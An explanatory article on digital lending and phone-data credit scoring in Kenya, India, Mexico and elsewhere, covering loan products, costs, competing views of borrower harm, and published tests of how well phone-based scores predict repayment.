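# Credit Scoring from Phone and Behavioral Data in Emerging Markets: Harms and Safeguards

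## How phone-based lending works

Digital credit means small, short-term loans handled entirely on a phone. The borrower applies, software approves or refuses the loan within minutes, the money arrives in an electronic account, and the borrower repays the same way, with little or no human involvement. Lenders in Africa, Asia and Latin America built the business during the 2010s. Many of their customers own nothing a bank would accept as collateral and have no file at a credit bureau, which collects lenders' reports on who borrowed and who repaid.

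Many people without a credit history have phones, and a lender can look at their records of calls, airtime purchases, text-message alerts, app use and mobile money transfers. Mobile money is money in an account with a phone company (Kenya's M-Pesa is the best-known service). Records like these are called behavioral data when lenders use them in place of a credit history. Software turns them into a credit score, a number that ranks applicants by their estimated chance of repaying, and the score helps determine who gets a loan and how large it is.

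Researchers and regulators disagree about whether borrowers benefit overall, partly because "digital credit" covers both a two-dollar overdraft from a bank and a loan from an unlicensed app whose operator threatens to phone the borrower's relatives.

### One loan from start to finish

M-Shwari, a phone-based loan in Kenya, is a convenient example because much about it is public. Safaricom, the country's dominant phone company, launched it in 2012 with the Commercial Bank of Africa, now part of NCBA, and researchers have since measured how access to it affected households. A loan goes through four stages: data collection, scoring, setting terms, and debt collection. Borrowers can be harmed at any stage.

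The data exist before the customer applies for a loan. MicroSave (2013), a consultancy on financial services for poor people, reported that an applicant needed to have been an M-Pesa subscriber for six months. An algorithm scored her using her M-Pesa transfers, her voice and data use, and her points in Safaricom's loyalty scheme. She filled in no paperwork, but she also had little say over which records the lender took, how long it kept them, or whether it might later use them for something other than scoring.

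The bank scores a customer when she opens the account, whether or not she ever borrows. She learns whether she qualifies and how much she can borrow, but never sees the score. In *Strengthening Resilience and Financial Health through Digital Credit*, a report for the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, Carboni concedes that scoring algorithms may exclude people with few or small transactions, including women and rural customers. A score that is too high can also lead the bank to approve a loan the borrower cannot repay.

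M-Shwari lends $1 to $100 for up to 30 days at a fee of 7.5%, according to *The Impact of Digital Credit in Developing Economies* (Robinson, Park and Blumenstock, 2022), a review of eight studies. The danger is that borrowers do not understand the price. The review cites research on Kutchova, a similar product in Malawi, where only a third of potential borrowers knew the interest rate, the due date or the existence of late fees. The lender also changed its terms without telling customers.

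Debt collection begins on day 31. CGAP, a financial-inclusion research group housed at the World Bank, described how M-Shwari handled it in its early years. The bank renewed an unpaid loan for another 30 days and texted the customer a warning that it would report her to the credit bureau. It sent more reminders on days 60 and 90, then reported her on day 120. It did not take her airtime or M-Pesa balance without her consent. Other lenders are harsher, and how harsh they can be depends a good deal on what data they gathered at the outset.

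A loan is in default when it is still unpaid a set number of days after its due date. This cut-off varies between lenders and between studies, so a default rate is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used. For example, a borrower who pays 40 days late has defaulted under a 30-day rule but not under a 90-day rule.

### The main types of lender

M-Shwari is a partnership between a phone company and a bank. The phone company supplies the customers and the records, and the bank supplies capital and a license. Together they see calls, airtime purchases and mobile-money transfers, but generally not what is stored on the handset. Such partnerships can be in a strong position to collect from defaulters, because the phone company runs the mobile-money account that receives the borrower's money. M-Shwari, as CGAP described it, did not take repayments from that account. Kutchova, which Airtel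 Malawi offers with FDH Bank, deducts late repayments from the borrower's mobile-money account. Fuliza, an overdraft from Safaricom and the Kenyan banks NCBA and KCB, covers an M-Pesa payment when the balance falls short and automatically recovers the debt from later deposits. The Kenyan technology site Techweez (2022) reported that Fuliza's terms also let the banks draw on a defaulter's M-Shwari savings or bank accounts after 30 days.

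Airtime loans are smaller still. A phone company, or a lender working through one, advances calling credit worth a few US cents to about two dollars and needs very little data. Robinson and colleagues review two cases. A Haitian operator made customers eligible automatically four weeks after they activated an account, and an East African lender looked at past airtime top-ups. Both took repayment out of the customer's next top-ups and charged no late fee, but a customer who defaulted lost their phone number.

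Companies such as Tala and Branch lend investors' money through a smartphone app, without a bank as intermediary. Tala has operated in Kenya, the Philippines, Mexico and India, and Branch in Kenya, India, Nigeria and Tanzania. App lenders are at a disadvantage because the mobile network's records belong to another company. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026), an ethnography of credit scoring in Nairobi, puts Safaricom's share of Kenya's telecom and financial-technology data above 95% and describes the technical and legal workarounds data teams use to build substitutes.

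Lenders without direct access to mobile-money records can use data from the borrower's phone instead. Unless the law or the app store forbids it, an app can ask for permission to read her text messages, contacts, location and list of other apps. Every M-Pesa transfer produces a text receipt, so the messages alone can provide a fairly complete account history. An app lender usually cannot empty a borrower's mobile-money account or cut off her number. It can charge for extra time (Tala's extension fee was 8% in the figures that Robinson and colleagues collected), report her to a credit bureau where the law allows, call and message her, and refuse to lend to her again. If it has copied her contacts, it can also call people she knows.

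In India, two firms often split the work. A regulated entity, a bank or finance company supervised by the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), makes the loan. A lending service provider acts on its behalf to find or score borrowers, or to service or collect loans. Together they can combine phone data with a credit-bureau file. If the borrower defaults, they can add late charges, report the default to the bureau and send collection agents. The borrower may know only the provider's app. This arrangement makes it less clear which firm is responsible, since the licensed firm may not be the one making the phone calls.

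An illegal app can look the same as a licensed one and ask for the same permissions. Its operator has no license to lose and little prospect of suing the borrower, so it relies on the contacts, photographs and messages on her phone, and can threaten to expose her to her family or employer. The Central Bank of Kenya's *Licensing of Digital Credit Providers* (2026) traces the country's licensing regime to public complaints about unregulated lenders, in particular their high cost, unethical debt collection and abuse of personal information.

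### The loan ladder

A lender that knows an applicant only through her phone can limit its risk by making the first loan small and offering a larger one each time she repays, a practice known as the loan ladder. The first loan puts only a few dollars at risk and gives the lender direct evidence of whether she repays. The GSMA described M-Shwari's first loan limit as based on the customer's use of Safaricom services. Later limits depended on her savings with M-Shwari and her repayment of earlier loans.

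Because borrowers earn higher limits by repaying, losing access to credit also serves as a penalty for default. Three of the eight products in the review by Robinson and colleagues charge no late fee and simply bar defaulters from future loans. For someone who has built up a high limit, losing it may hurt more than the debt. However, repaying a small loan is weak evidence that a person's income can support a bigger one.

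Repeat lending also matters to the lender's finances. If a lender makes one loan to each borrower at a 7.5% fee and defaulters repay nothing, about 93% of borrowers must repay in full for it to recover the money it lent, before any other costs (0.93 × 1.075 ≈ 1). Carboni reports that providers commonly plan for default rates of 30–40%, but does not say how late a loan must be to count as a default. If those defaults were total losses, the fee would have to be between 43% and 67% of each loan to break even. Fees are mostly far lower, so presumably much of the "defaulted" money is repaid late, or profits from repeat customers cover the losses.

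Kutchova charged a 10% fee on its loans and had a default rate of 15%. Robinson and colleagues write that it was profitable anyway because so many customers repaid late and incurred a 12.5% penalty for every 15 days, up to three times. A lender with these terms earns more from a customer who struggles and eventually pays than from one who pays on time.

### What a loan costs

Lenders usually quote a fee for the period of the loan. The annual percentage rate (APR) expresses the cost, fees included, as a yearly rate, so that loans of different lengths can stand side by side. M-Shwari charges 7.5% for 30 days, and a year holds 365/30, or about 12.17, such periods:

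- Without compounding: 7.5% × 12.17 ≈ 91% a year.
- With compounding: 1.075^12.17 − 1 ≈ 141% a year.

The compounded figure applies to a borrower who takes a new loan every 30 days to cover both the old loan and its fee. Writers on digital credit use both methods, often without saying which. Robinson and colleagues, for instance, put M-Shwari's rate at "well over 100% APR", which a 7.5% fee reaches only with compounding.

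M-Shwari fees have carried a 20% excise duty since the 2021/22 financial year, according to NCBA's *Change of Excise Duty Collection Process* (2024). The duty raises the charge from 7.5% to 9% of the loan, or about 110% a year without compounding and 185% with it. On a loan of Sh1,000 (a little under $8), the borrower pays Sh90 in fees and duty.

Both yearly figures differ slightly from what a late borrower pays. Under its June 2023 terms, NCBA charges the second fee only on the principal still unpaid at day 31, not on the first fee, so a borrower who leaves Sh1,000 unpaid for 60 days pays Sh180 in fees. Each fee is also flat, so a borrower who repays Sh1,000 after ten days still pays Sh90, an annual rate of nearly 330%.

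Short loan terms raise annual rates sharply. Kutchova's 10% for 15 days is 243% a year without compounding. Carboni gives an APR of 80–100% for a seven-day loan at 7–10%, but this is a mistake because even 7% a week is 365% a year. The East African airtime lender charged 15–75% for seven days, or up to about 3,900% a year. Its largest loan was 32 US cents, so the charge on a loan was at most 24 cents. An annual rate on such a loan is much more informative for someone who borrows every week than for someone who borrows twice a year.

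### How much lending there is

Kenya has some of the fullest figures on phone-based lending, but it is a poor guide to the region. Mwesigwa and colleagues report that 32% of Kenyan adults in the World Bank's Global Findex 2025, a survey of adults about their finances, had borrowed from a mobile-money provider. Carboni, using the same survey, reports that these borrowers made up 86% of Kenyans who took a formal loan in 2024. The share of adults who had borrowed from a mobile-money provider was 22% in both Uganda and Ghana and 7% across Sub-Saharan Africa.

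The Central Bank of Kenya's totals cover loans from licensed digital credit providers, a category of non-bank firms that includes the app lenders. The latest total is 9.6 million loans worth Sh165.1 billion (about $1.27 billion) as of August 2026, according to Capital FM's *CBK licenses 29 more digital lenders, taking total to 281* (2026). This is almost certainly the amount outstanding, although the bank says that lenders have "granted" these loans, which could suggest a cumulative total. People Daily quoted the same series at Sh109.8 billion for November 2025, and Capital FM's *CBK: Digital loans nearly double to Sh110.1bn in 2025* (2026) gives Sh110.1 billion as the outstanding balance one month later. Most of these loans are for less than Sh20,000 and last between a week and two months, according to Sacco Review's *Digital lenders overtake microfinance banks with ksh 76.8bn in June 2025*.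 With such short terms, cumulative lending would be several times larger.

Kenya's outstanding digital loans doubled in the year to June 2026, reaching Sh153.8 billion, according to The Rio Times' *Kenya Digital Loan Book Doubles in a Year* (2026). Most of the increase came from additional accounts, but loans also got larger. Business Daily's *Average digital loan jumps to Sh16,341 as more Kenyans borrow for food* reports that the average rose 17.4% during 2025. Capital FM calls the average "broadly unchanged", but the balances and account numbers in its article imply an increase of about 15%.

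M-Shwari and Fuliza are missing from these totals because banks provide them. Under Safaricom's *M-Shwari Terms & Conditions*, an M-Shwari account is an account with NCBA, a licensed bank. Capital FM's *Fuliza loans jump 49pc to Sh1.47tn* (2026) gives Safaricom's figures for such products as sums paid out over a year, so the same shilling counts again each time somebody borrows it. Pulse's *New scoring models push KCB mobile loans to Sh1.5B per day* gives KCB's figures for mobile lending in the same way, and KCB's total probably includes its share of Fuliza.

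| Figure | Date or period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 32% of Kenyan adults | 2024 | People who borrowed from a mobile-money provider, each counted once |
| Sh165.1 billion | August 2026 | Loans apparently outstanding at licensed non-bank digital lenders |
| Sh1.47 trillion | Year to March 2026 | Fuliza overdrafts paid out |
| Sh95 billion | Year to March 2026 | M-Shwari loans paid out |
| Sh73.8 billion | Year to March 2026 | KCB M-Pesa loans paid out |
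| Sh544 billion | 2025 | All mobile loans paid out by KCB |

The Fuliza total is so large because people use the service very often for small amounts. At an average overdraft of Sh218, it implies more than six billion overdrafts in the year, or about one per day for each of its 17.7 million customers. If each M-Shwari loan lasts about a month, M-Shwari's Sh95 billion corresponds to only about Sh8 billion outstanding at any moment, roughly a twentieth of what the licensed non-bank lenders have outstanding.

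## Three views of what the loans do

Arguments about whether digital credit helps or hurts borrowers usually reflect one of three views. On the access view, phone data lets lenders serve people whom banks cannot assess, and heavy borrowing shows that customers find the loans worth their price. On the extraction view, lenders use surveillance, repeat debt and pressure to profit from people who regularly run out of money, and better scoring would not change that. On the conduct view, small digital loans are tolerable or even useful, and the harm comes from practices a regulator can ban, such as hidden charges and calls to a borrower's relatives. Few people hold any of these views strictly. For example, Kenya's lenders now ask for regulation, and some of their angriest critics want rules that a central bank could write.

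### The access view

A small loan is expensive to make in person. At M-Shwari's 7.5% fee, a $10 loan earns 75 cents, which would not pay for a loan officer's trip to a village. *The Potential of Digital Credit to Bank the Poor* (Björkegren and Grissen, 2018) describes how phones change this. Mobile money makes it cheap to send a loan and collect repayment, and the phone records behavior that software can use to predict who will repay.

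Supporters add that banks overlook many people who would repay. In PYMNTS's *Microcredit Puts Loans Within Reach of Emerging-Market Consumers*, a Tala executive says the company's customers "don't fit in the box". They work several small jobs and cannot produce the credit scores or bank statements that traditional lenders want. Carboni notes that 70% of adults in Sub-Saharan Africa borrowed money in 2024 but only 12% used a formal lender, and that 40% have a mobile money account whose records a lender could use. She sees particular benefits for women, because software does not harass applicants and women can borrow by phone without asking relatives. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, regards phone-based scores as a way for borrowers to reach ordinary credit. Its *Cracking the Credit Code* (2026), which draws on a mapping of 448 scoring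 firms, says that first-time borrowers who repay build a history that other lenders can check.

Demand is another argument for the loans. *Kenyans borrow Sh500mn daily from digital lenders, DFSAK* (Capital Business, 2025) reports that the Digital Financial Services Association of Kenya, which represents lenders, put borrowing at Sh500 million a day, by more than 8 million people a month. That is less than Sh1,900 (about $15) per borrower per month. Repeat borrowers have paid the fee before and presumably think the loan is worth it. Economists who studied Kutchova, a loan in Malawi, write in VoxEU that customers became more likely to borrow after a lesson on its terms, probably because other credit there costs about as much. Misunderstanding the price may therefore not explain the demand, which the economists take as a sign that the loans provide "a valuable financial service".

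The industry's spokesperson, Kevin Mutiso, has argued that digital lenders' prices cannot be compared with banks' because the two work in such different conditions, as Umidha reported in *DLAK still defending pricey rates*. A lender without collateral has to recover its losses on defaulters from the customers who repay.

Lenders also point to their results. Tala says its 92% repayment rate shows that its data models work. In *The Power of Data*, High (2025), the company's head of data science, writes about "radical trust" in overlooked people and cites an academic study of Kenyan customers as proof that the loans improved their finances. Tala's *A Shared Journey* (2025) reports on a survey the company commissioned of 847 borrowers in Kenya, Mexico and the Philippines. About half said they had not had access to a similar loan before, and 82% reported a better quality of life. But the survey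 covered repeat customers, so people who defaulted or gave up after one loan had little chance to answer.

Holders of this view accept that the loans can harm borrowers. Carboni calls some rates exorbitant and warns they could push poor borrowers into a spiral of debt. In allAfrica's *Ai Already Decides Who Gets a Loan in Kenya* (2026), Mutiso, who now chairs the lenders' association, admits that millions of Kenyans ended up on credit-bureau blacklists over mobile loans, many smaller than Sh500. His slogan is "Regulate the use, not the technology". He wants lenders to explain every automated refusal and offer human review on request, and he would put opaque, self-learning systems under stricter rules than simple scorecards. He acknowledges that high standards would also protect the licensed firms he represents from competitors.

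### The extraction view

Donovan and Park (2019), in *Perpetual Debt in the Silicon Savannah*, describe the typical borrower differently. They accept that banks ignore many Kenyans, but write that many loan app users are also "regularly broke". A street trader earns money daily but owes rent monthly and school fees each term. Salaried workers often run short by the middle of the month. A loan covers the gap, but its fee makes the next gap bigger, so the borrower soon needs another loan, perhaps one from Tala to repay Branch. If this is right, heavy demand mostly reflects how often people run out of money, and is poor evidence that the loans are worth their price.

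Donovan and Park (2022), in *Knowledge/Seizure*, explain how lenders profit from the shortage. Most loans last 30 days, so a lender that has borrowed money for a term of several years can lend it out about twelve times a year and charge a fee each time. A data scientist in the industry said that by the time a customer's limit has risen enough to worry the lender, her earlier fees have already covered the possible loss. At M-Shwari's price, however, it would take thirteen loans of Sh1,000 to bring in Sh975 in fees, which roughly covers one default on a loan of that size but not on a loan of Sh5,000.

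Donovan and Park doubt that data matters as much as lenders advertise. They cite an analyst who said that a few signs of wealth, such as spending on airtime or owning an iPhone, are largely enough to predict who will repay. They attribute repayment to pressure and, at Safaricom, to control of the payment system. For example, Fuliza deducts repayments automatically, and M-Shwari can take unpaid debts from a customer's linked savings. They also cite industry figures for 2018 in which borrowers repaid 94% of Safaricom's loans but only 71% of loans from lenders without its data and collection facilities. But Safaricom has both better data and better means of collection, and either could explain the gap, so these figures are weaker evidence for their argument than they appear.

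They therefore expect little from better scoring. A score predicts repayment, and a customer who repays by going without essentials or borrowing elsewhere still looks like a good risk. They are also skeptical of disclosure rules, because people who borrow to pay the rent would need the money even if they understood the terms. They have little faith in Kenyan regulators either. The state owns part of Safaricom, which paid Sh565 billion in taxes between 2010 and 2019, so the government has reasons to protect the company's income.

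Privacy critics focus more on the data itself. Donovan and Park discuss Shoshana Zuboff's work on "surveillance capitalism," which examines how companies collect records of behavior and turn them into predictions. They reply that Safaricom also takes money and time, which a critique centered on data can miss. For someone who objects mainly to surveillance, better scoring could make matters worse, because it gives lenders a reason to collect more data.

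Groups that represent borrowers can be just as angry but more hopeful about the law. LBH Jakarta, a legal aid institute, accuses the Indonesian state of neglect in its *Self Help Tool Kit* (2021), a handbook for people in trouble with online loans, and calls for limits on interest, closer supervision and sanctions. It also prepared a lawsuit against the president, parliament and the financial regulator over the lack of such rules, according to Tempo's *LBH Jakarta to File Citizen Lawsuit Against Jokowi over Online Loan*. Kim and Duvendack (2025), drawing on interviews in Kenya, likewise link blacklisting, aggressive collection and exorbitant rates to a lack of suitable regulation. These critics are closer to the conduct view than to Donovan and Park on the remedy.

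### The conduct view

Innovations for Poverty Action, a research nonprofit, and the Center for Effective Global Action at the University of California, Berkeley, published a joint review of the evidence in January 2024. In *The Promise and Harms of Digital Credit*, Innovations for Poverty Action hopes that the review will "temper both the fears of critics and optimism of proponents". The reviewers found little reason in early studies to think that a small digital loan in itself harms the average borrower. They were more worried about hidden prices, overcharging, fraud and predatory collection. Lenders can do business without these practices, so the reviewers want closer market monitoring and better consumer protection from regulators.

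Part of their case rests on what borrowers would do otherwise. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Mobile Instant Credit* describes informal loans as unreliable, unregulated and generally even more expensive than digital ones, though more flexible about repayment. On this reasoning, a borrower who can't get a digital loan may turn to a moneylender. Carboni, by contrast, writes that friends, family and other informal sources are cheaper for many people, though they may not have enough to lend and may expect favors in return. Whether a digital loan at 7.5% a month is a good deal can therefore depend on whether the borrower would otherwise go to a moneylender or to a relative who would lend for less.

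India's central bank holds a version of the conduct view. In August 2022 the Reserve Bank of India announced rules meant to support the "orderly growth" of digital lending while dealing with mis-selling, privacy breaches, exorbitant rates and unethical debt recovery. For example, lenders must state the full yearly cost before the borrower signs, and apps may collect only the data they need, with her consent. But the rules bind only lenders that the bank regulates and the firms working for them. The bank's working group left illegal lenders, often the worst offenders, to the central government.

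Some of the industry's own advice goes beyond disclosure. Carboni wants lenders to check that borrowers can repay without giving up essentials, and to stay away from borrowers' social contacts unless the law specifically allows it. She also recommends "positive friction", such as giving borrowers a short quiz on the terms before the loan goes through or holding late-night requests until morning.

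The conduct view holds only if some lenders can follow the rules, charge a price borrowers can afford and stay in business. If many lenders depend on late fees, as Kutchova apparently did, strict rules might end the loans without producing better ones. That outcome would be consistent with Donovan and Park's view.

### The factual questions that divide them

The six questions below are ones that evidence could at least partly answer.

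The accuracy of the scores bears on all three views. The access view holds only if the scores can separate repayers from defaulters among people with no credit history. If the scores do little better than guessing, and lenders get their money back mainly through pressure or by taking deposits, that supports the extraction view. If a few simple indicators work nearly as well as thousands, lenders have a weak case for reading messages and contacts. That would support the conduct view, because a regulator could restrict the data without cutting off much credit.

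Evidence about who gains access to credit would help in judging the three views. It would support the access view if banks had turned away many of the borrowers, and if a good repayment record later helped them get larger or cheaper loans. It would support the extraction view if most borrowers already had other debts, or if one digital loan led only to more digital loans. The conduct view would gain support if women or rural customers miss out because of how lenders design their scores, and audits can correct this.

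To find out whether the loans leave borrowers better off, researchers need to compare similar people who did and did not get one. Clear gains in income or in the ability to cope with emergencies would support the access view, and clear losses would support the extraction view. An average effect near zero is harder to interpret. It fits the conduct view's idea that the product is tolerable, but it could also result from modest gains for most borrowers and serious losses for a few. The VoxEU article also cautions that the lenders in the early studies were relatively reputable, so the results may not apply to illegal apps.

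Repeat borrowing alone does not show whether debt is building up. A market trader who borrows every morning to buy stock and repays every evening may be doing well, while a tenant who takes a bigger loan each month to clear the last one is in trouble. To tell them apart, researchers need to know what each borrower earns and what she owes all her lenders. Debts that keep growing even among well-informed customers of law-abiding lenders would support the extraction view. If clearer terms or fee caps slow the growth, that would support the conduct view. The access view would be best supported if most people borrow occasionally and clear their debts from income.

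A lender can use an applicant's contact list to judge her application and later, when collecting the debt, to shame her. A lenders' group in Kenya blamed such shaming on a few "rogue" firms, according to Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site. If that is true and enforcement stops those firms, it favors the conduct view. If repayment at mainstream lenders drops once they can no longer reach borrowers' contacts, some of the repayment they credited to good scoring came from pressure, as the extraction view suggests. If their scoring becomes less accurate and they turn away good customers, that supports the access view's claim that the data opens up credit. A ban removes both uses at once, as Google's 2019 restriction on Indian loan apps did, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Privacy Comes at a Cost for Fintech Borrowers*. Researchers therefore have to work out which loss mattered.

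The effects of regulation can help test the three views. If the conduct view is right, rules will reduce abuses while useful lending continues. If lenders leave and their customers go without credit or borrow at higher cost, the access view's worries about heavy regulation were justified. If licensed lenders obey the rules and their customers' debts still mount, that favors the extraction view. Complaint numbers alone cannot show which view is right. The Kenyan lenders' association credits its code of conduct with cutting complaints from 4,000 a month to a handful, Capital Business reported, but a drop like that could also mean that borrowers have started complaining elsewhere or have given up complaining.

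## How the scores are built and how well they predict repayment

To build a credit score, a lender compares the phone records of past borrowers who repaid with the records of those who did not, then scores each new applicant by which group they resemble. In published tests, these scores rank borrowers clearly better than chance, and often better than a thin credit-bureau file does, but they still misjudge many people.

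### From phone records to a score

Björkegren and Grissen (2019) describe the method in unusual detail in *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment*. They worked with a phone company in a middle-income South American country that was moving prepaid customers to monthly bills. This in effect lent each customer about $30 in calls a month, and the company wanted to know who would pay.

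Building a score starts with a set of past borrowers and a rule for what counts as default. Björkegren and Grissen counted customers as in default once they were more than 15 days late, because the phone company cut them off at that point. *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History* (Chioda, Gertler and colleagues, 2024), a study of a Mexican credit card, left out people who had made their first purchase less than 120 days earlier. These people had not had long to default, so including them would have made default look rarer than it was. Whatever the rule, a customer who repaid only because a collector pressured them counts as a good borrower.

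The next step is to turn raw logs into features, a fixed set of numbers for each person. A call log lists the time, duration, cell tower and phone numbers for each call. Björkegren and Grissen tallied this activity in many ways, such as calls by hour of the day or minutes spent talking to each contact. They then summarized each tally by its average, spread, trend and repeating cycles, which gave them about 5,500 features. Many have an intuitive link to repayment. For example, someone whose phone use follows a monthly cycle may have a salary. An app lender can treat text alerts similarly, by extracting the date, amount and balance from each mobile-money receipt.

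The phone data used to build a score has to predate the loan, because a lender deciding on an application has no later records. ITU's *Use of telecommunications data for digital financial inclusion* describes how the developers of MobiScore, an earlier phone-based score, matched call records with credit reports on the same people. Björkegren and Grissen object that the MobiScore study looked at calls people made after they had defaulted, when the default may have changed their habits.

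Software then combines the features into a prediction. Logistic regression, the traditional method, gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and converts the total into a probability of default. A one-unit increase in a feature multiplies the odds of default by a fixed amount, which depends on the feature's weight. *Financial Inclusion and Alternate Credit Scoring for the Millennials* (Agarwal, Alok and colleagues, 2020) found that an Indian app lender's customers who had a banking or share-trading app on their phones had 0.68 times the odds of default of those who didn't. If a borrower's risk would otherwise be 13% (odds of 13 to 87), having such an app lowers the estimate to about 9%.

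A decision tree splits borrowers into groups instead. It might separate them by how many people they call, then split each group by age. The prediction for a new applicant is the past default rate of the group she ends up in. A random forest averages many trees, each grown on a different random sample of borrowers. Björkegren and Grissen used 500 trees. Boosted trees are grown one after another, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. Trees can pick up combinations that a simple regression misses. For example, a fall in calls might matter only for people without a regular wage.

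A flexible model can also fit its training data too closely. *Mobile Phone Usage Data for Credit Scoring* (Ots, Liiv and Tur, 2020) used data on only 2,503 customers of a European lender. Its decision tree correctly classified practically every borrower in the training data but only 57% of those held back for testing. Labeling everyone a good payer would have been right about 61% of the time. A lender therefore needs to test a score on borrowers whose records were not used to build it, ideally ones who borrowed later, because it will use the score on future applicants.

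Finally, the lender sets a cut-off. The Mexican card company aimed to approve applicants with a predicted default risk of up to 20%, and Chioda and colleagues calculate that about 10% of those approved would default. The right cut-off depends on what a loan earns. A single M-Shwari loan breaks even at a default risk of about 7%, but lenders that expect years of repeat fees can accept far more. One practitioner in Nairobi told Mwesigwa and colleagues to expect 20–30% of new mass-market borrowers to default.

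A lender can rank applicants by expected profit instead of risk of default. Lu, Zhang and Li (2019), in *The Value of Alternative Data in Credit Risk Prediction*, studied a Chinese online lender that charged for late payment. When it approved fewer than 35% of applicants, it would have earned more by choosing those most likely to pay late but in full than by choosing those least likely to default. This is troubling for the argument that wider access to credit helps borrowers, since the most profitable customers by this measure are people who struggle to pay on time. The result may not hold everywhere. In the later version of the Mexican study, Blumenstock, Chioda and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained to predict profit earned about as much as one trained to predict default.

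### AUC and Gini

AUC is the usual measure of how well a score ranks people. It is the chance that a randomly chosen repayer has a better score than a randomly chosen defaulter. Suppose three borrowers who repaid had scores of 80, 70 and 50, and two who defaulted had scores of 60 and 40. The repayer has the higher score in five of the six possible repayer-defaulter pairs (all but 50 and 60), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tied pair would count as half.

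Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The Gini, which data scientists in Nairobi commonly use, puts the same information on a scale from 0 to 1:

Gini = 2 × AUC − 1

In the example, the Gini is 2 × 0.83 − 1, or about 0.67. An AUC of 0.6 corresponds to a Gini of only 0.2, so readers need to know which measure a lender is quoting.

Both measures depend only on the order of the scores. If a lender halved every predicted risk, the AUC would stay the same, but the lender would expect half as many defaults as it got. Neither measure accounts for loan size or the cost of a mistake. There is no official pass mark, though Chioda and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that 0.6 is desirable where data are scarce and 0.7 where they are plentiful.

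### The South American test

Björkegren and Grissen had records for 7,068 customers, 11% of whom defaulted. The phone company had chosen fairly heavy phone users, but it included people from across the range of credit histories to learn who was risky. About 85% had a file at the credit bureau, often with little in it. The phone data typically covered 16 weeks of calls and texts, but not their content, and excluded top-ups and mobile-money transfers.

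The first tests used customers from the same period who were randomly held out of the training data. Models built on credit-bureau records had AUCs of 0.51 to 0.57, hardly better than guessing. With phone records, a random forest reached 0.71 and a logistic regression 0.76. Adding the bureau records to the phone records raised the best AUC only to 0.77.

Those phone figures overstate how well the model predicts repayment. The company moved customers to monthly bills over many weeks, and the default rate varied from week to week. A model can infer from phone records which week a customer switched and use that week's default rate in its prediction. This helps it predict defaults among other customers from the same week, but not among next year's applicants.

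Björkegren and Grissen checked for this by training the models on earlier customers and testing them on later ones. The forest's AUC fell from 0.71 to 0.63 and the regression's from 0.76 to 0.60. They also built models that compared customers only with others who had joined in the same week. This version of the forest scored 0.62 in the original test and 0.64 on later customers. The bureau models scored 0.51 and 0.55 on later customers. An AUC a little above 0.6 is therefore a better estimate than 0.76 of what the company could have expected. The estimate is rough because there was only one later period and the features for that test came from half as many weeks of records.

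Even with the more conservative random forest, the fifth of customers rated riskiest still defaulted 2.8 times as often as the fifth rated safest. About 12% of customers with bureau files defaulted. If the company had accepted only the half of this group rated safer, the default rate would have been 9.7% using the best bureau model and 8.3% using phone records. The half rated safer on phone records still included about a third of these defaulters.

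The access view depends more on the results for the 1,025 customers who had no bureau file. Phone records predicted their repayment about as well as everyone else's, with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.77 in the same-period tests. If the company had accepted only those whose predicted risk matched that of the safer half of customers with files, 6.6% of them would have defaulted, compared with 10% of all customers without files. A lender could therefore use the phone score to find lower-risk borrowers among people the bureau could not score.

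This early result, first circulated in 2015, concerns phone bills. Customers who defaulted lost their service, which may be a stronger reason to pay than most cash lenders can offer. Grissen had also worked for the Entrepreneurial Finance Lab, the credit-scoring firm that arranged the data. But the phone company later adopted a similar scoring system, presumably because it expected to make money from it.

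### Newer tests in India and Mexico

Agarwal and colleagues studied a much larger sample of 417,578 applications to an Indian app lender between 2016 and 2018. The lender approved 272,931 of them. The customers were mostly young salaried workers earning about $527 a month, roughly three times the country's median income per person, so the study is weak evidence about poor borrowers.

The CIBIL score, from an Indian credit bureau, had an AUC of 0.59. A regression using simple phone data, such as the types of apps installed and the number of contacts, did about as well, at 0.60. Adding patterns from call logs raised this to 0.66. Defaulters tended to concentrate their calls on fewer people and to miss more incoming calls. Random forests reached 0.77 with the simple phone data alone. The improvement may come from real combinations of variables that the regression missed, or from changes over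 time, which the South American models picked up.

For borrowers without a CIBIL score, the AUC was 0.58 with a regression and between 0.64 and 0.77 with machine-learning methods. Chioda and colleagues cite AUCs from the 2023 version of the study of 0.674 for people without a credit history and 0.738 for people with one, when the model also included bureau data. Payment records seem to help predict repayment by Indian businesses too. In *Fintech Lending and Cashless Payments*, Ghosh, Vallée and Zeng (2026) found that small firms that relied more on digital payments defaulted less, even after accounting for their credit scores.

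The Mexican study is a more direct test of scoring people with no credit history. Rappi, a delivery app, offers a credit card in partnership with a bank, and Chioda and colleagues examined 123,042 cardholders who had no traditional credit score. They used boosted trees to predict who would fall more than 60 days behind, and reached an AUC of 0.752. The AUC was higher for people with a longer history on the app, at 0.777 for those with at least 27 purchases and 0.707 for those with no more than two. The researchers tested the model on a random fifth of borrowers rather than the latest ones, so the result could be too high for the same reason as the first South American figures.

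| AUC in each test | Credit-bureau data | Phone and app data | People with no bureau file or score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Björkegren and Grissen, same period | 0.51–0.57 | 0.62–0.76 | 0.63–0.77 |
| Björkegren and Grissen, later customers | 0.51–0.55 | 0.59–0.64 | – |
| Agarwal and colleagues, regression | 0.59 | 0.60–0.66 | 0.58 |
| Agarwal and colleagues, machine learning | 0.58 | 0.72–0.77 | 0.64–0.77 |
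| Chioda and colleagues | – | – | 0.75 |

Much higher figures are reason for suspicion. In *Credit Risk Estimation with Non-Financial Features*, Denknalbant, Sezdi and Kutlu (2026) report AUCs of about 0.96 for 100,000 synthetic residents of Istanbul, whom they generated from public statistics with the help of a language model. They used seven rules to decide who defaulted, so their models mostly had to learn those rules, which is much easier than predicting what real borrowers will do.

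### How much data a lender needs

The conduct view's case for restricting data collection depends partly on how well a score can predict repayment from only a few harmless records. Shema (2019), in *Effective credit scoring using limited mobile phone data*, tested scoring from airtime top-ups alone. A top-up record shows when a customer bought airtime and how much she spent, but not whom she called, where she was or what her messages said. To the extent that top-ups predict repayment well enough, a lender has little reason to copy her contacts, which leaves debt collectors with fewer people to threaten.

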